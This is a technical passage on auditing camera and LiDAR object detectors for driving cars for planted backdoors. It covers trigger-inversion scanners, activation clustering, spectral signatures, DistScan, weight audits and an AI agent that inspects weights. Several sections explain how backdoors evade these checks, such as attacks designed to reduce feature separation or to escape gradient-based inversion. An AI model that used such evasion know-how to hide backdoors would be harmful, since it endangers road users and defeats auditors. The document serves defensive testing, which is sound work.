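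Django also reduces the number of pairs before the search begins. A backdoored model is often slightly biased towards the target class even without the trigger. Django therefore runs the model on clean images of each class and keeps a pair if the target class is often among the five most likely classes for the boxes. On MS-COCO, this cut the 6,320 pairs to about 93. The right pair was still on the list for at least 88% of the backdoored models, but for the others it had been removed, so the search could not find it.

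Shen and colleagues tested Django on 168 detectors, about half of them backdoored. The average AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.59 for the older methods. (AUC is another name for AUROC, here applied to whole models instead of single labels.) When they removed the new weighting, the AUC fell to 0.75 from between 0.88 and 1.00, but this comparison used only eight models of each detector type.

### How ODSCAN searches

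Several of the same researchers then developed ODSCAN, which also covers phantom objects and shifted boxes. It needs about 20 clean images per class and works in three stages.

**Preselection.** The program puts random patches on or near objects of each class and records how strongly the model's output shifts towards each other class. It keeps the five class pairs with the strongest shifts. The idea is that a backdoored model needs only a small change in input to switch from the victim class to the target class, so even a random patch moves it part of the way.

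**Region search.** The program places a square, usually 5% to 10% as wide as the image, on or near the victim object. It optimises the colours inside the square and the corners of a polygon that crops the pattern. For the first 20 rounds, it tries to change all the relevant boxes to the target class at once. For the next ten, it weights each box by the detector's current confidence that the box belongs to the target class, so the few boxes that respond soon dominate the search. The detector's thousands of raw boxes already cover nearly every part of the image, so the program does not have to predict where a shifted box will end up. It can treat a shift as one box turning into background and another turning into an object.

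ODSCAN flags a model only if the recovered pattern works on at least 60% of the images and the target class has a confidence of at least 0.8. It checks confidence because patches can also fool clean detectors, often on more than half of the images. In a comparison of five backdoored and five clean models, the average confidence was over 0.95 for recovered triggers and 0.8, right at the threshold, for patches on clean models. Adding the confidence check raised accuracy on 24 models by a little over 8 percentage points, or about two more models classified correctly.

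The preselection saves a great deal of time. ODSCAN took about seven minutes per model on average, while Neural Cleanse and two similar methods, adapted to detectors, took around 50 hours. But Cheng and colleagues attribute some of the missed phantom-object backdoors to keeping only five pairs.

A driving detector may not need such a strict preselection. With the ten nuScenes classes and the background, there are only 11 × 10 = 110 pairs. The running times for the older methods work out to 26 to 149 seconds per pair, depending on the dataset and detector, so searching all 110 would take about one to five hours. Larger images and models would take longer, but even a few days would be acceptable before a release.

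### ODSCAN's results in its own tests and in TrojAI

Cheng and colleagues report that ODSCAN averaged 0.94 accuracy on 594 models, 290 of them backdoored, compared with 0.61 for the older methods. The detailed results of their main comparison account for only 265 models. ODSCAN classified 251 of these correctly, missing 6 of 129 backdoored models and wrongly flagging 8 of 136 clean ones. The researchers gave the older methods an advantage by choosing the threshold that maximized each one's accuracy.

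ODSCAN detected 96% of the backdoors that caused misclassification, 94% of those that made objects disappear, all 15 that shifted a bounding box, and 14 of the 16 that created phantom objects.

The TrojAI programme held two rounds on object detection, in which the organisers ran each team's method on models the team had not seen. According to Reese and colleagues, the best AUC was 0.96 in the round of August 2022 and 0.93 in the harder round of February 2023. The Purdue University team that developed ODSCAN achieved both results. A customised version of ODSCAN won the first round, and the standard version came second with 0.951. The standard version won the second round with 0.926, far ahead of the next entry at 0.763.

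The results are strong, but the conditions were favourable. The triggers were mostly small polygons, and a model was included only if its trigger worked at least 90% of the time. The images were everyday photographs, aerial photographs and synthetic traffic signs. Cheng and colleagues also point out in *BEAGLE* that participants in the earlier rounds knew the trigger's type, size range and possible locations in advance. A company that has bought a detector doesn't have this information.

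### Triggers that are not small patches

*BEAGLE* measured how much the accuracy of backdoor detection depends on guessing the right type of trigger. For each of five types, it mixed 20 backdoored image classifiers with 20 clean ones, so labeling them at random would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | ABS | Scanner built by BEAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch that works on all classes | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
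| Patch that works on one class | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| "Nashville" photo filter | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| "Toaster" photo filter | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Slight warping of the whole image | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

Neural Cleanse worked only for the kind of trigger it was designed for. ABS, which also looks for individual neurons that a backdoor has taken over, did better on patches that affect one class because it searches pair by pair. With a special setting for filters, its accuracy reached 0.90 on the Nashville filter but dropped to 0.58 on one-class patches.

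The last column is not a fair comparison, because BEAGLE starts with about ten triggered images from an attack. It separates each into a clean image and a trigger, then builds a scanner for that type of trigger. A tester with no suspicious recordings can't use it. It could be useful after an incident, when a company has footage of a car ignoring a pedestrian and wants to check its other models for a similar backdoor.

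Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, take a different approach and make the type of trigger part of the search. Their program first transforms the image, then applies the mask and pattern, and then transforms the result back:

φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·p).

If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. If φ converts the image into another representation, a small change there can correspond to a filter or a slight warping of the whole picture. The program uses two neural networks as φ and its inverse, and trains them together with m and p.

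So much freedom would let the program turn any image into a convincing picture of the target class. UNICORN therefore requires the changed image to look similar to the original. It also requires a small part of the model's internal features to determine the answer, whatever else the image shows, because backdoors tend to behave that way. In one comparison, adding this second condition raised the share of images on which the recovered triggers worked from 65% to 94%.

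Across eight types of trigger, the triggers UNICORN recovered worked on about 96% of images not used in the search. For image warping on one network, the figure was almost 100%, compared with 62% for Neural Cleanse. These tests used only backdoored models, so they show that UNICORN can find an effective trigger when there is one, but not how often it would find an equally effective one in a clean model. A wider search has more chances of finding such a trigger in a clean model.

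UNICORN was tested on image classifiers and one image encoder trained without labels, but not on detectors. It recovered a square patch from the poisoned encoder, and the patch worked on 97% of images, on average, in classifiers built on that encoder. A driving company could therefore search a downloaded backbone for patch triggers before training a detector on it, at least if it can name the target classes that matter, as it easily can with pedestrians, cars and cyclists.

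### Scene-level attacks

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues reported testing ODSCAN on the 216 backdoored detectors they had assembled to study raw predictions. All have scene-level backdoors, in which one trigger gives every object in view the same wrong label, makes every object disappear, or fills the scene with phantom objects, depending on the attack. ODSCAN flagged none of the 216 backdoored detectors and none of the 72 clean models, so its accuracy was 50% in all 12 combinations of attack, dataset and detector. Tripling the number of search steps did not help.

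One reason the researchers give is that ODSCAN's preselection looks for one victim class that turns into one target class, whereas a trigger that fills the scene with arbitrary phantom objects has no particular target. Another is that ODSCAN assumes a trigger works only near its victim, while a scene-level trigger can be anywhere in the image. The last is that ODSCAN searches only for patches of a single colour, and some of their triggers had patterns such as a chessboard.

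This explanation is convincing for the phantom objects but less so for the other two attacks. If a trigger turns every object into a bus, "pedestrian to bus" and "car to bus" are both valid pairs, which should make the preselection easier. Cheng and colleagues make the same argument, and in their test of this attack, ODSCAN classified 59 of 60 models correctly. They also describe a search that optimises the whole pattern, not just one colour, and it recovered a hollow circle and a traffic sign when they gave it the target class.

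The two tests differ in their images, most of their detectors and how varied the triggers were, and any of these could explain the gap. The single-colour restriction may come from the version or settings that Wang and colleagues used. They also had a competing method of their own, DistScan, which checks the raw predictions for unusual class frequencies instead of reconstructing a trigger. Still, they used the settings published for ODSCAN, as many testers would. ODSCAN's mean AUC was 0.58 in a further 18 combinations, 12 of which involved attacks on individual objects, so its poor performance was probably not limited to scene-level attacks.

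If ODSCAN finds nothing, that is not evidence against a scene-level backdoor. A search for one would need a different objective, such as the total number of confident boxes in the scene, and could not rely on a victim class, a target class or a fixed distance between trigger and object. It would save some computation because there would be no pairs of victim and target classes to go through.

### Conditions, several triggers and ordinary objects

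According to Reese and colleagues, trigger inversion assumes that the trigger is consistent and causes a small change in the model's features. The red-car backdoor shows how this can fail. If one car in ten is red, even the exact mark works on only about 9% of the tester's images, far below ODSCAN's 60% threshold. A set of 20 car images also has a 12% chance of containing no red cars (0.9^20). The tester can repeat the search on separate sets of images, such as red cars, night scenes or wet roads, but somebody has to think of each condition first, and each one adds another full search.

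The compute needed, which TrojAI lists as a limitation, depends heavily on how much the tester is willing to assume. One ODSCAN scan takes seven minutes. Testing every combination of ten image sets, 110 pairs and three patch sizes requires 3,300 searches, or 55 hours on one processor at a minute each. That is still manageable, but adding unknown combinations of conditions soon makes the search impractical.

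Several triggers with the same target class can also pull the search in different directions, and a program that stops after finding one will miss the others. One TrojAI team, from SRI International, ran the search repeatedly and rewarded patterns that differed from the earlier ones, which improved backdoor detection in image classifiers. The same precaution is sensible for object detectors, since an attacker who has planted one trigger for pedestrians may well have planted a second.

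Triggers that look like ordinary content are also difficult, according to TrojAI's final report, but ODSCAN has had some success with them. Cheng and colleagues tested it on backdoors triggered by two ordinary objects appearing together, and it classified 79 of 80 models correctly by finding a patch that resembled one of the objects. However, the images were synthetic, and each kind of object probably looked much the same in all of them. Real umbrellas vary in colour and shape, and the backdoor in *CIS-BA* depends on how the person holds the umbrella. A single flat patch may not represent that well enough to reach the threshold.

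An attacker can also make the search harder. One TrojAI team showed that backdoors can be trained to escape gradient-based inversion and still work normally. Finding no trigger is therefore better evidence that the model has no carelessly planted backdoor or accidental shortcut from the data than that it has no backdoor planted by someone who expected the scan.

### LiDAR, fusion and video

The detectors in the Django, ODSCAN and DistScan studies work on single camera images, so their results can't be carried over to LiDAR. A point cloud has no fixed grid of pixels to mask, so a program reconstructing a LiDAR trigger would have to add, move or remove points. It would also have to produce only points that a laser scanner could measure, because an attacker couldn't build a trigger that appears as a cluster of points behind a solid wall. The reflective plate from *MOBA* mainly changes how many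 laser pulses return from a car's rear window. A search over only the size, position and reflectivity of such plates would be much smaller than a search over arbitrary points.

For fusion detectors, the simplest option is to search the camera image while leaving the LiDAR data unchanged, and then do the reverse. The camera search should in principle cover triggers like the camera-only patch in *BadFusion*. Searching one sensor at a time would miss a backdoor that needs both at once.

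TrojAI has addressed a similar problem in vision-language models, where some backdoors work only if a visual trigger and a certain text appear together, much like the graffiti and the change of language in the DriveVLM study. A method called TIJO searches for both parts at the same time. Reese and colleagues report that it raised the AUC from 0.6 to 0.92 on a public collection of such models. It does this by searching the features of detected objects instead of pixels, so the visual part of the result is a list of numbers that can't be printed and shown to a camera. The same approach might work for a camera and a LiDAR, but the TrojAI report describes it only for images and text.

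For video models, the search must also cover changes over time. A static patch can stay on the same object from frame to frame, which requires tracking the object but no new method. But a trigger can also be a movement, such as two cars overtaking together, which a pixel mask can't describe compactly. Searching over the paths of other vehicles in a simulator would be more practical for such triggers. For LiDAR, fusion and video models, testers currently have to rely more on known triggers and on checks of the training data.

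### What to do with a recovered pattern

A recovered pattern needs more testing before it counts as a finding. The search program chose it because it worked on about 20 images, so its success rate on those images overstates how well it works on others. The first step is to add it to new scenes, preferably from other streets and days, and to run the same three versions as for a known trigger on both the suspect model and a reference detector. A good control is the same patch with its pixels shuffled, which keeps the size, position and colours but changes the design.

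Suppose the pattern hides the pedestrian in 70 of 100 fresh scenes, the shuffled patch does so in 9, and the reference detector misses the pedestrian in 11 when shown the original pattern. Then the effect is real and specific to this model. If the reference detector had missed 60, the pattern would more likely exploit a general weakness of such detectors, perhaps because it looks like something they have learned to ignore. Even a specific effect may come from an accidental shortcut rather than a planted backdoor, but a model that reliably misses pedestrians when the patch is present needs fixing either way.

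The next step is to find out what the pattern represents. The tester can move it, rescale it and cover parts of it to see which features matter, and then search the training images for similar-looking objects. If a yellow triangle turns up on cars in 16 frames from the same supplier, the provenance record shows which other frames to check. The recovered pattern is often only an approximation of the real trigger, so a photograph of the actual object from the training data is a better basis for further tests.

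For the physical test, the tester needs to know the pattern's real size. A camera with a 70-degree field of view covers a width of about 14 metres at a distance of 10 metres, so a patch that takes up 5% to 10% of the image width is 0.7 to 1.4 metres wide, about the size of a poster. At 30 metres it would have to be 2 to 4 metres wide, so an attacker would need a billboard or the side of a van. The tester can print the pattern at a realistic size, mount it where the search placed it, and record full approaches to both the original and the shuffled version.

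If the printed pattern has no effect, the model may still have a backdoor. Printing changes colours, and fine details blur with distance, so a rough reconstruction may fail on the road even though the attacker's trigger works there. The tester should try the similar objects from the training data. The digital result should stay recorded as an unexplained failure until someone has found its cause or retrained the model and repeated the search.

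## Auditing internal features, raw predictions and weights

Some audits look for traces that a backdoor leaves in the model's internal features (a representation audit), raw predictions or weights, instead of searching for a trigger. Most are faster than trigger inversion. They also don't have to represent the trigger, so a trigger such as a person holding an umbrella overhead is no harder for them than a coloured square. However, they usually produce only a suspicion, and the tester then has to design a test to check it.

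Which audits are possible depends on what the supplier has handed over.

| Audit | What the tester needs | Sign of a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures | The suspect training data and the model's features | A separate group of examples within one class |
| DistScan | Clean images, raw predictions, class counts of the training data | Classes predicted too often or too rarely |
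| Module disagreement (MIA) | Internal scores of a two-stage detector; triggered images in the published version | Two parts of the detector contradict each other |
| Weight statistics | Weights and a set of reference models | Unusual values in some layers |
| Linear probe | Features of images with and without a suspected trigger | A direction in the features that stands for the trigger |
| AI agent | Weights | Local changes that don't fit the rest of the network |

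### Activation clustering

The two oldest audits both date from November 2018 and need the training data. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) is based on the idea that a poisoned model uses two different sets of features to assign the same label. Suppose an attacker has put sticky notes on stop signs and labelled them as speed limits. The model recognises real speed limit signs by their usual appearance, but it recognises the altered signs by the look of a stop sign plus the note. The internal features of images labelled as speed limits should therefore form two groups.

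The method works as follows:

1. Train the model on the suspect data.
2. Run every training image through it and save the features from the last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Sort the images by label, and compress the features in each class to about ten numbers per image.
4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns every point to the nearer of two centres and keeps moving the centres until nothing changes.
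5. Decide whether one of the two clusters is poisoned.

The last step is the difficult one, because k-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class. Chen and colleagues tried three ways to decide whether a cluster is poisoned. The first compares cluster sizes. Clean classes split between 50:50 and 70:30, while classes with 15% poisoned images usually split 85:15. The second uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. The third and most reliable is to train a new model without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify the excluded images. The cluster was harmless if most of them get their old label back. If most get one particular other label, they are probably poisoned, and the new label is their true class.

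On LISA, a collection of American traffic signs filmed from a moving car, Chen and colleagues separated poisoned from clean images without error, with 15% or 33% poisoning. They also mixed altered stop signs and altered speed limits into the varied class of warning signs, and the clusters were again perfect. But the silhouette score and relative cluster size would have been little use for detecting the poison there. The score was 0.09 with and without poison, and the 71:29 split was about as uneven as in some clean classes. Only retraining clearly distinguished the two cases. The retrained model gave the left-out images their old label about six times as often as the most common other label when the class was clean, but almost never when it was poisoned.

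These conditions were easy because the poisoned share was very large. On LISA, a share of 10% or less was too small to create a working backdoor.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each image instead of splitting the class in two. For each class, the program averages the features of all n images to get h̄ and finds the direction v along which the features vary most. An image with features h then gets the score

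s = ((h − h̄) · v)²,

the squared projection of its centred features on the main direction of variation. The tester sets an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, removes one and a half times that many from the top of the ranking in each class, and retrains.

Suppose a class has 100 images. Along v, the 95 clean images lie between −2 and 2 with an average of 0, and the five poisoned images all lie at 10, so the class mean is 0.5. Each poisoned image scores (10 − 0.5)² ≈ 90, and no clean image scores more than (−2 − 0.5)² ≈ 6. Discarding the seven highest-scoring images therefore removes all five poisoned images and two clean ones.

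Clean images also vary, so v may not point towards the poisoned ones. Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the squared distance between the means of the two groups is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. This guarantee requires the means to be about 11σ apart if 5% of the class is poisoned, and about 61σ apart if 16 cars out of 10,000 are poisoned. The method may still work at smaller distances, but detection gets harder as the poisoned share falls.

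In tests on CIFAR-10, the features separated the mislabeled images from the clean ones. Adding planes with a false "bird" label to the birds raised the largest singular value, a measure of the spread along v, from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. The same method applied directly to the pixels found nothing. After the flagged images were removed and the model was retrained, the attack success rate (ASR) was often within one percentage point of the rate at which a clean model makes the same mistake.

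### When half of a class is poisoned

One would expect more poison to be easier to find, and up to a point it is. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, tested both methods on chest X-rays and on CIFAR-10, with five training runs for each setting. On the X-rays, activation clustering caught at least 99.5% of the poisoned images on average. The CIFAR-10 results look strange:

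| Share of all CIFAR-10 images poisoned | Share of the target class poisoned | AUROC of spectral signatures | Poisoned images caught by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.93 | 92% |
| 5% | 33% | 0.81 | 96% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.55 | 0% |

At 10% poisoning, the backdoor had an attack success rate of 97%. Tamang attributes the clustering failure to a rule meant to prevent false alarms, which makes the program ignore any cluster containing more than 35% of its class. Half of the target class was poisoned, so no cluster was small enough to flag.

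Tamang does not explain why spectral signatures failed, but the scoring formula is probably the reason. An image's score is its squared distance from the class mean. If clean and poisoned images form two groups of equal size at −5 and 5, the mean is 0 and every image scores 25. The proof by Tran and colleagues also assumes that less than half of the class is poisoned.

This matters for driving data because some classes are rare. If a dataset has 500 real construction vehicles and an attacker labels 500 pedestrians as construction vehicles, the attacker has poisoned half of that class but hardly any of the dataset. A tester should therefore look at sample images from both clusters in each rare class, whatever their sizes and scores.

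Activation clustering also raised false alarms. For two of the five models trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 harmless images, about 3% of the data in each case. It flagged none for the other three. The runs differed only in their random seed, so it's worth repeating the audit on a second training run before anyone reviews the flagged images by hand.

### Whether poisoned and clean examples separate

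Both methods assume that poisoned and clean examples end up in different places in the feature space. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports that this held for six published attacks but not for two that the researchers designed to reduce the separation. The table gives the share of poisoned images that each method removed from CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs, when 150 of the 50,000 images were poisoned. SPECTRE is a later version of spectral signatures with a more robust estimate of how clean features vary.

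| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint image blended over the whole picture | 54% | 0% | 96% |
| Clean-label | 94% | 33% | 100% |
| Trigger that works on one source class | 63% | 33% | 100% |
| Designed to reduce separation, blended | 13% | 0% | 7% |
| Designed to reduce separation, patches | 10% | 0% | 0% |

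The attacks in the last two rows are counterexamples to the assumption, and they still had ASRs of 77% and 98%. Qi and colleagues could still see a small difference between the groups using their knowledge of which images were poisoned, but a tester doesn't have that knowledge.

The first four rows are at least as important in practice. SPECTRE found nearly all of the poison, so the groups must have been separate, but activation clustering often missed it. The 33% probably means that activation clustering found almost all of the poison in one run and none in the other two. An audit can therefore fail even when its assumption is true. Spectral signatures also did better on the clean-label attack than one might expect of a method developed for false labels.

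Other studies had found similar gaps. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that spectral signatures found no poisoned images for most pairs of classes, even though the method was given the poisoned class. *PiDAn* (2022) reports that spectral signatures removed less than 30% of the poisoned examples in a test on German traffic signs. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025), poisoned recordings formed no visible cluster under one attack on speech models that perform several tasks. Driving models often perform several tasks too, but a result about speech may not apply to them.

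Newer detection methods, such as the one in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), still rely on backdoor features and ordinary features being separable. Some kind of assumption may be unavoidable. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that detecting poisoned examples is an ill-defined task without assumptions about the data or the attack. Testers benefit from knowing which assumption a method makes and whether another method in the same audit makes a different one.

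Clustering is harder for object detectors because an image contains many objects and some attacks delete labels. Clustering whole street images would mostly separate day from night, so the tester has to cluster the features of each labelled object instead. This works for false labels, but a pedestrian whose box the attacker has deleted becomes part of the background, along with everything from sky to shop windows, and two clusters won't isolate the pedestrians. It is better to cluster only the unlabelled regions where another detector detects a pedestrian. With 16 poisoned cars among thousands, as in the LiDAR attack *MIRAGE*, k-means would probably split the class into near and far cars rather than isolate the 16.

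### Why clean images may show nothing

If a buyer without the training data runs the same audits on clean images, the suspicious features may never become active.

Suppose one unit in the network measures how much the image resembles the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1, and outputs

u = max(0, resemblance − 0.8).

The resemblance of clean images to the trigger is between 0 and 0.3, so u is exactly 0 for all of them. The mean, spread and clusters of the features are therefore the same as they would be without the unit, and adding ten thousand more clean images doesn't change this. When the trigger is in view, u jumps to 0.2, and if the following layers multiply it by a large enough weight, the model fails to detect the pedestrian.

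A tester could instead list all units that stay inactive on clean images. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier defence that removes the inactive units first, continues until accuracy drops by a set amount, and then retrains the network on trusted data. But ordinary networks also have inactive units, some of which respond to rare things like a horse on the road. The listed units are therefore worth inspecting, but removing them all could leave the car unable to recognise a horse.

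An audit on clean images can detect a backdoor only if the backdoor also changes the model's behaviour on those images in some small way that test scores don't measure. There is now some evidence that backdoors do this in object detectors.

### DistScan

Wang and colleagues published DistScan in August 2026 and compared it with ODSCAN. DistScan relies on the observation that a clean detector's raw predictions contain the classes in roughly the same proportions as the training labels. In a backdoored detector, these proportions shift, even when the image contains no trigger.

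The tester needs the raw predictions, a few hundred clean images and the number of labelled objects per class in the training data, but not the weights. The procedure is short:

1. Prepare the images. For a one-stage detector, which finds and classifies objects in a single pass, use complete images. For a two-stage detector, which first proposes regions and then classifies each one, use crops of single objects, ten per class.
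2. Run the model and keep every raw prediction with a confidence of at least 0.0005.
3. Count the predictions for each class over all the images, and divide by the total to get the predicted frequencies Q.
4. Compare Q with the training frequencies P, and flag the model if the difference exceeds a threshold.

The measure of difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With M = (P + Q)/2, the average of the two distributions, it is

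JS = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M),

where the sums run over the classes. It is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for distributions with no class in common.

Suppose 70% of the labelled objects in the training data are cars, 20% are pedestrians and 10% are cyclists. One detector's raw predictions are 69% cars, 21% pedestrians and 10% cyclists, which gives a divergence of about 0.0001. A second detector predicts 80% cars, 5% pedestrians and 15% cyclists, which gives a divergence of about 0.028, several hundred times as large. Pedestrians contribute 0.024 of the 0.028.

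Chance alone also produces a divergence of about (k − 1)/(8N) for k classes and N independent predictions. With three classes and 1,000 predictions, this is 0.00025, so the first detector's 0.0001 is no larger than chance would produce. With 80 classes and the same number of predictions, it is about 0.01. Raw predictions overlap heavily and are far from independent, so the real noise is larger.

### How well DistScan worked

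The main experiment used 288 models. Wang and colleagues trained two detectors, the one-stage YOLOv5 and the two-stage Faster R-CNN, on MS-COCO and on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 classes. For each of the four combinations of detector and dataset, they trained 18 clean models and 18 backdoored models for each of the three scene-level attacks that ODSCAN had missed.

DistScan's mean accuracy was 96.99%, where guessing would give 50%. It flagged 204 of the 216 backdoored models and raised one false alarm. It did slightly better on YOLOv5 than on Faster R-CNN. In 18 further settings, with attacks on individual objects and two more detector designs, its mean AUROC was 0.87, which is useful but clearly weaker than its result in the main experiment.

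The method will probably perform worse in practice than in these tests. Each group has only 18 models, so even 18 detections out of 18 are compatible with a true detection rate of 85%. The main experiment used the thresholds that gave the best accuracy on the models being evaluated, and these seem to have differed between attacks. The same 18 clean YOLOv5 models trained on MS-COCO caused one false alarm in the test for one attack and none in the tests for the other two, which can't happen with a single threshold. A tester doesn't know the attack, so can't choose the threshold this way. Wang and colleagues also tried setting the threshold from clean models alone, which is the realistic procedure.

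Results for two-stage detectors are sensitive to the settings. On Faster R-CNN models trained on MS-COCO, raising the confidence limit from 0.0005 to 0.001 cut accuracy from 95% to 68%. Using complete images instead of crops had about the same effect. Results for YOLOv5 were much less sensitive, with mean accuracies of at least 90% at all five confidence limits tested.

Nobody has published results for DistScan on driving data, where the mix of objects changes with the place and the time of day. The second detector in the example above might have been tested on images of a suburb with few pedestrians and many cyclists. Testers can check for this by running an independently trained detector on the same images. If its predictions shift in the same way, the images are the likely cause. If they stay close to the training frequencies, the difference comes from the suspect model. Testing a bought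 model also requires the supplier to disclose its class counts, which a supplier who planted the backdoor could alter to match the model's predictions.

### Disagreement between the parts of a detector

Module inconsistency analysis (MIA) is an older audit that works only on two-stage detectors. The first stage, the region proposal network, gives each region a score r for how likely it is to contain an object. The second stage gives the region a classification score p. If a backdoor is mainly in the second stage, a pedestrian may still get a high score from the first stage but a low one from the second. In *Towards Robust Object Detection*, Zhang (2024) computes |r − p| for every region, discards negligible differences, averages the rest and flags the model if the average is above 0.58.

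In tests on four two-stage detectors with an attack that makes objects disappear, the average was 0.46 to 0.55 in the clean condition and 0.61 to 0.72 in the backdoored one. The threshold falls between these ranges, with little margin on either side. A larger problem is that the published algorithm takes triggered images as input. A tester who has such images already knows the trigger and can just count how many pedestrians the model misses.

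Wang and colleagues compared MIA with DistScan on their Faster R-CNN models, where MIA's mean accuracy was 69% and DistScan's was 96%. For the attack that fills the scene with phantom objects, MIA's AUROC was 0.00 on both datasets, so practically every backdoored model had less disagreement between its stages than every clean one. The disagreement score therefore separated the two groups almost perfectly, but in the opposite direction from the one MIA is designed to detect. This fits well with Wang and colleagues' explanation that the attack corrupts both stages together. A tester who uses such a score should flag unusually low values as well as unusually high ones, using clean detectors of the same design to show what is normal.

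Zhang also uses the disagreement to repair the model, by resetting the part that disagrees most and retraining on clean data. After the repair, the scores on triggered and clean images are identical to three decimals on six measures for all four detectors, which is hard to believe of two different sets of images. The repair also lowered mAP on clean images by 5 to 8 points, although Zhang reports a loss below 4% in the paper's summary.

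### Weight statistics and linear probes

A tester with white-box access can examine the weights without running the model. The usual approach is to collect reference models of the same design, some clean and some with known backdoors, and summarize each layer with a few numbers, such as the average size of the weights or their largest singular value. The tester trains a simple classifier on these numbers to tell backdoored models from clean ones, then applies it to the suspect model. Once the reference models exist, this takes seconds.

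The TrojAI programme had several teams work on such methods. Reese and colleagues conclude that they are fast and work best on small models with a reference set, but become much less effective on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor are no longer statistically significant. This is plausible because a backdoor that noticeably changes 10,000 weights affects 1% of a network with a million weights but only 0.00025% of one with four billion, so the average over a whole layer of the larger network hardly changes.

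Building the reference set is the most time-consuming part for a driving company. Training twenty clean and twenty backdoored detectors, at two days each, takes 80 days on one machine. The classifier also learns only the kinds of backdoor that somebody thought to plant in the reference models.

TrojAI also looked at linear probes, which use features instead of weights. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each feature by a number, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. To check a suspicion about umbrellas, the tester would collect features from images with and without an umbrella overhead, train the probe on half of them, and test whether it can tell which of the rest came from images with an umbrella.

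A successful probe is not by itself evidence of a backdoor, because any decent detector has features that differ between images of people with and without umbrellas. To test whether this difference affects detection, the tester can shift a clean pedestrian's features along the direction defined by the probe's weights and run the rest of the network. If the pedestrian's score collapses in the suspect model but hardly changes in a reference detector under an equivalent shift, the suspicion of a backdoor becomes much stronger. A linear probe requires a suspected trigger, so it is better for examining a candidate than for finding one.

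### An AI agent that reads the weights

In November 2026, Dabholkar and colleagues used an AI agent (a language model that can write and run its own analysis programs) to inspect a model's weights. The agent could read the weights but couldn't run the model, and it had no clean version for comparison and no sample images. It had to decide whether somebody had edited the model, and it could answer "undetermined".

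The agent flagged every backdoored model and judged every clean one unedited. The study had produced seven backdoored vision-language models from five public ones. Three of the five moderate image content, and two answer questions about text in images. The moderation models have between 0.9 and 4.3 billion weights. In its notes, the agent described a few layers with unusually large values, next to layers that looked smooth, and weights that favoured one answer. When it found large weights in a clean model, it checked whether they were a normal feature of the design.

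This result is striking because summary statistics tend to fail on models of this size. Unlike a fixed statistic, an agent can investigate why a value is large.

The sample is small, though. Seven detections out of seven are compatible with a true detection rate of 65%, even treating the models as independent, which they aren't because all seven backdoors came from the same technique. Dabholkar and colleagues don't give the number of clean models. If there were only the five originals, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 45%.

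The kind of backdoor matters more than the numbers, because all seven came from direct edits to finished weights, which change a few places and leave the rest alone. Poisoned data act through ordinary training, which adjusts nearly every weight a little, so an agent may find no altered area that stands out. None of the models was a driving detector. Developers also edit weights when they compress a model or adapt it to a new camera, so evidence of editing does not prove that a model has a backdoor. Before relying on such an agent, a company should try it on its own detectors, including some that its engineers have modified for harmless reasons and some with backdoors from poisoned data.

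The weight audit is still worth running because it needs only the weight file and is aimed at the case that an audit of the training data can't cover.

### From an audit result to a targeted test

A cluster of suspicious training examples is the easiest result to work with because people can look at the images. Chen and colleagues shrank the images in each cluster and arranged them in a mosaic. For the poisoned cluster in the speed-limit class, the mosaic showed rows of stop signs, each with a sticky note, so both the trigger and the affected class were visible.

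Suppose activation clustering on a driving dataset separates 120 of the 2,000 objects labelled "car" from one supplier, and the crops show people next to a fallen traffic cone. A model retrained without those 120 objects classifies 110 of them as pedestrians and 6 as cars. The tester now has a trigger (a fallen cone), a victim (pedestrians) and a failure (misclassification as a car), and can film 60 scenes in the usual three versions, with an upright cone as the control object. The tester then runs the original model on these scenes and can use the retrained model as a baseline.

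The shift often suggests which class a backdoor affects, but DistScan doesn't reveal the trigger. On clean images, the detectors predicted a class more often if the attack targeted it and less often if the attack hid it. Scene-wide disappearance and phantom objects changed many classes at once. In the example with 5% pedestrians instead of 20%, the tester would first suspect a backdoor that hides pedestrians. The tester can then move the pedestrian rows to the top of the coverage table and begin the trigger search with the pair "pedestrian to background". Searching a single pair is quick enough to leave time for larger patches, more colours and separate runs for night and rain. If many classes have shifted, the tester should start with the tests for scene-wide corruption.

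If a weight audit or an agent identifies particular layers as suspicious, the search can target them. The program then looks for a pattern that activates the suspicious units as strongly as possible, rather than one that makes pedestrians disappear. Suppose the result looks like a yellow triangle, and real yellow triangles make the model miss pedestrians in 40 of 60 scenes. The tester can then set the suspicious weights to zero and repeat the test. If the misses drop to 3 and the clean mAP stays the same, those weights carry the backdoor. If the clean mAP collapses too, the weights were also used for normal detection, and the experiment is less conclusive.

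If the targeted tests find nothing, the tester should run the same audit on two or three clean detectors of the same design, trained on similar data. If the same flag appears for them, it probably comes from the design or the images. If it appears only for the suspect model, it is still unexplained. For a model that decides when a car brakes, retraining from trusted data may well take less work than continuing to look for the reason.

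## Measuring how well the checks themselves work

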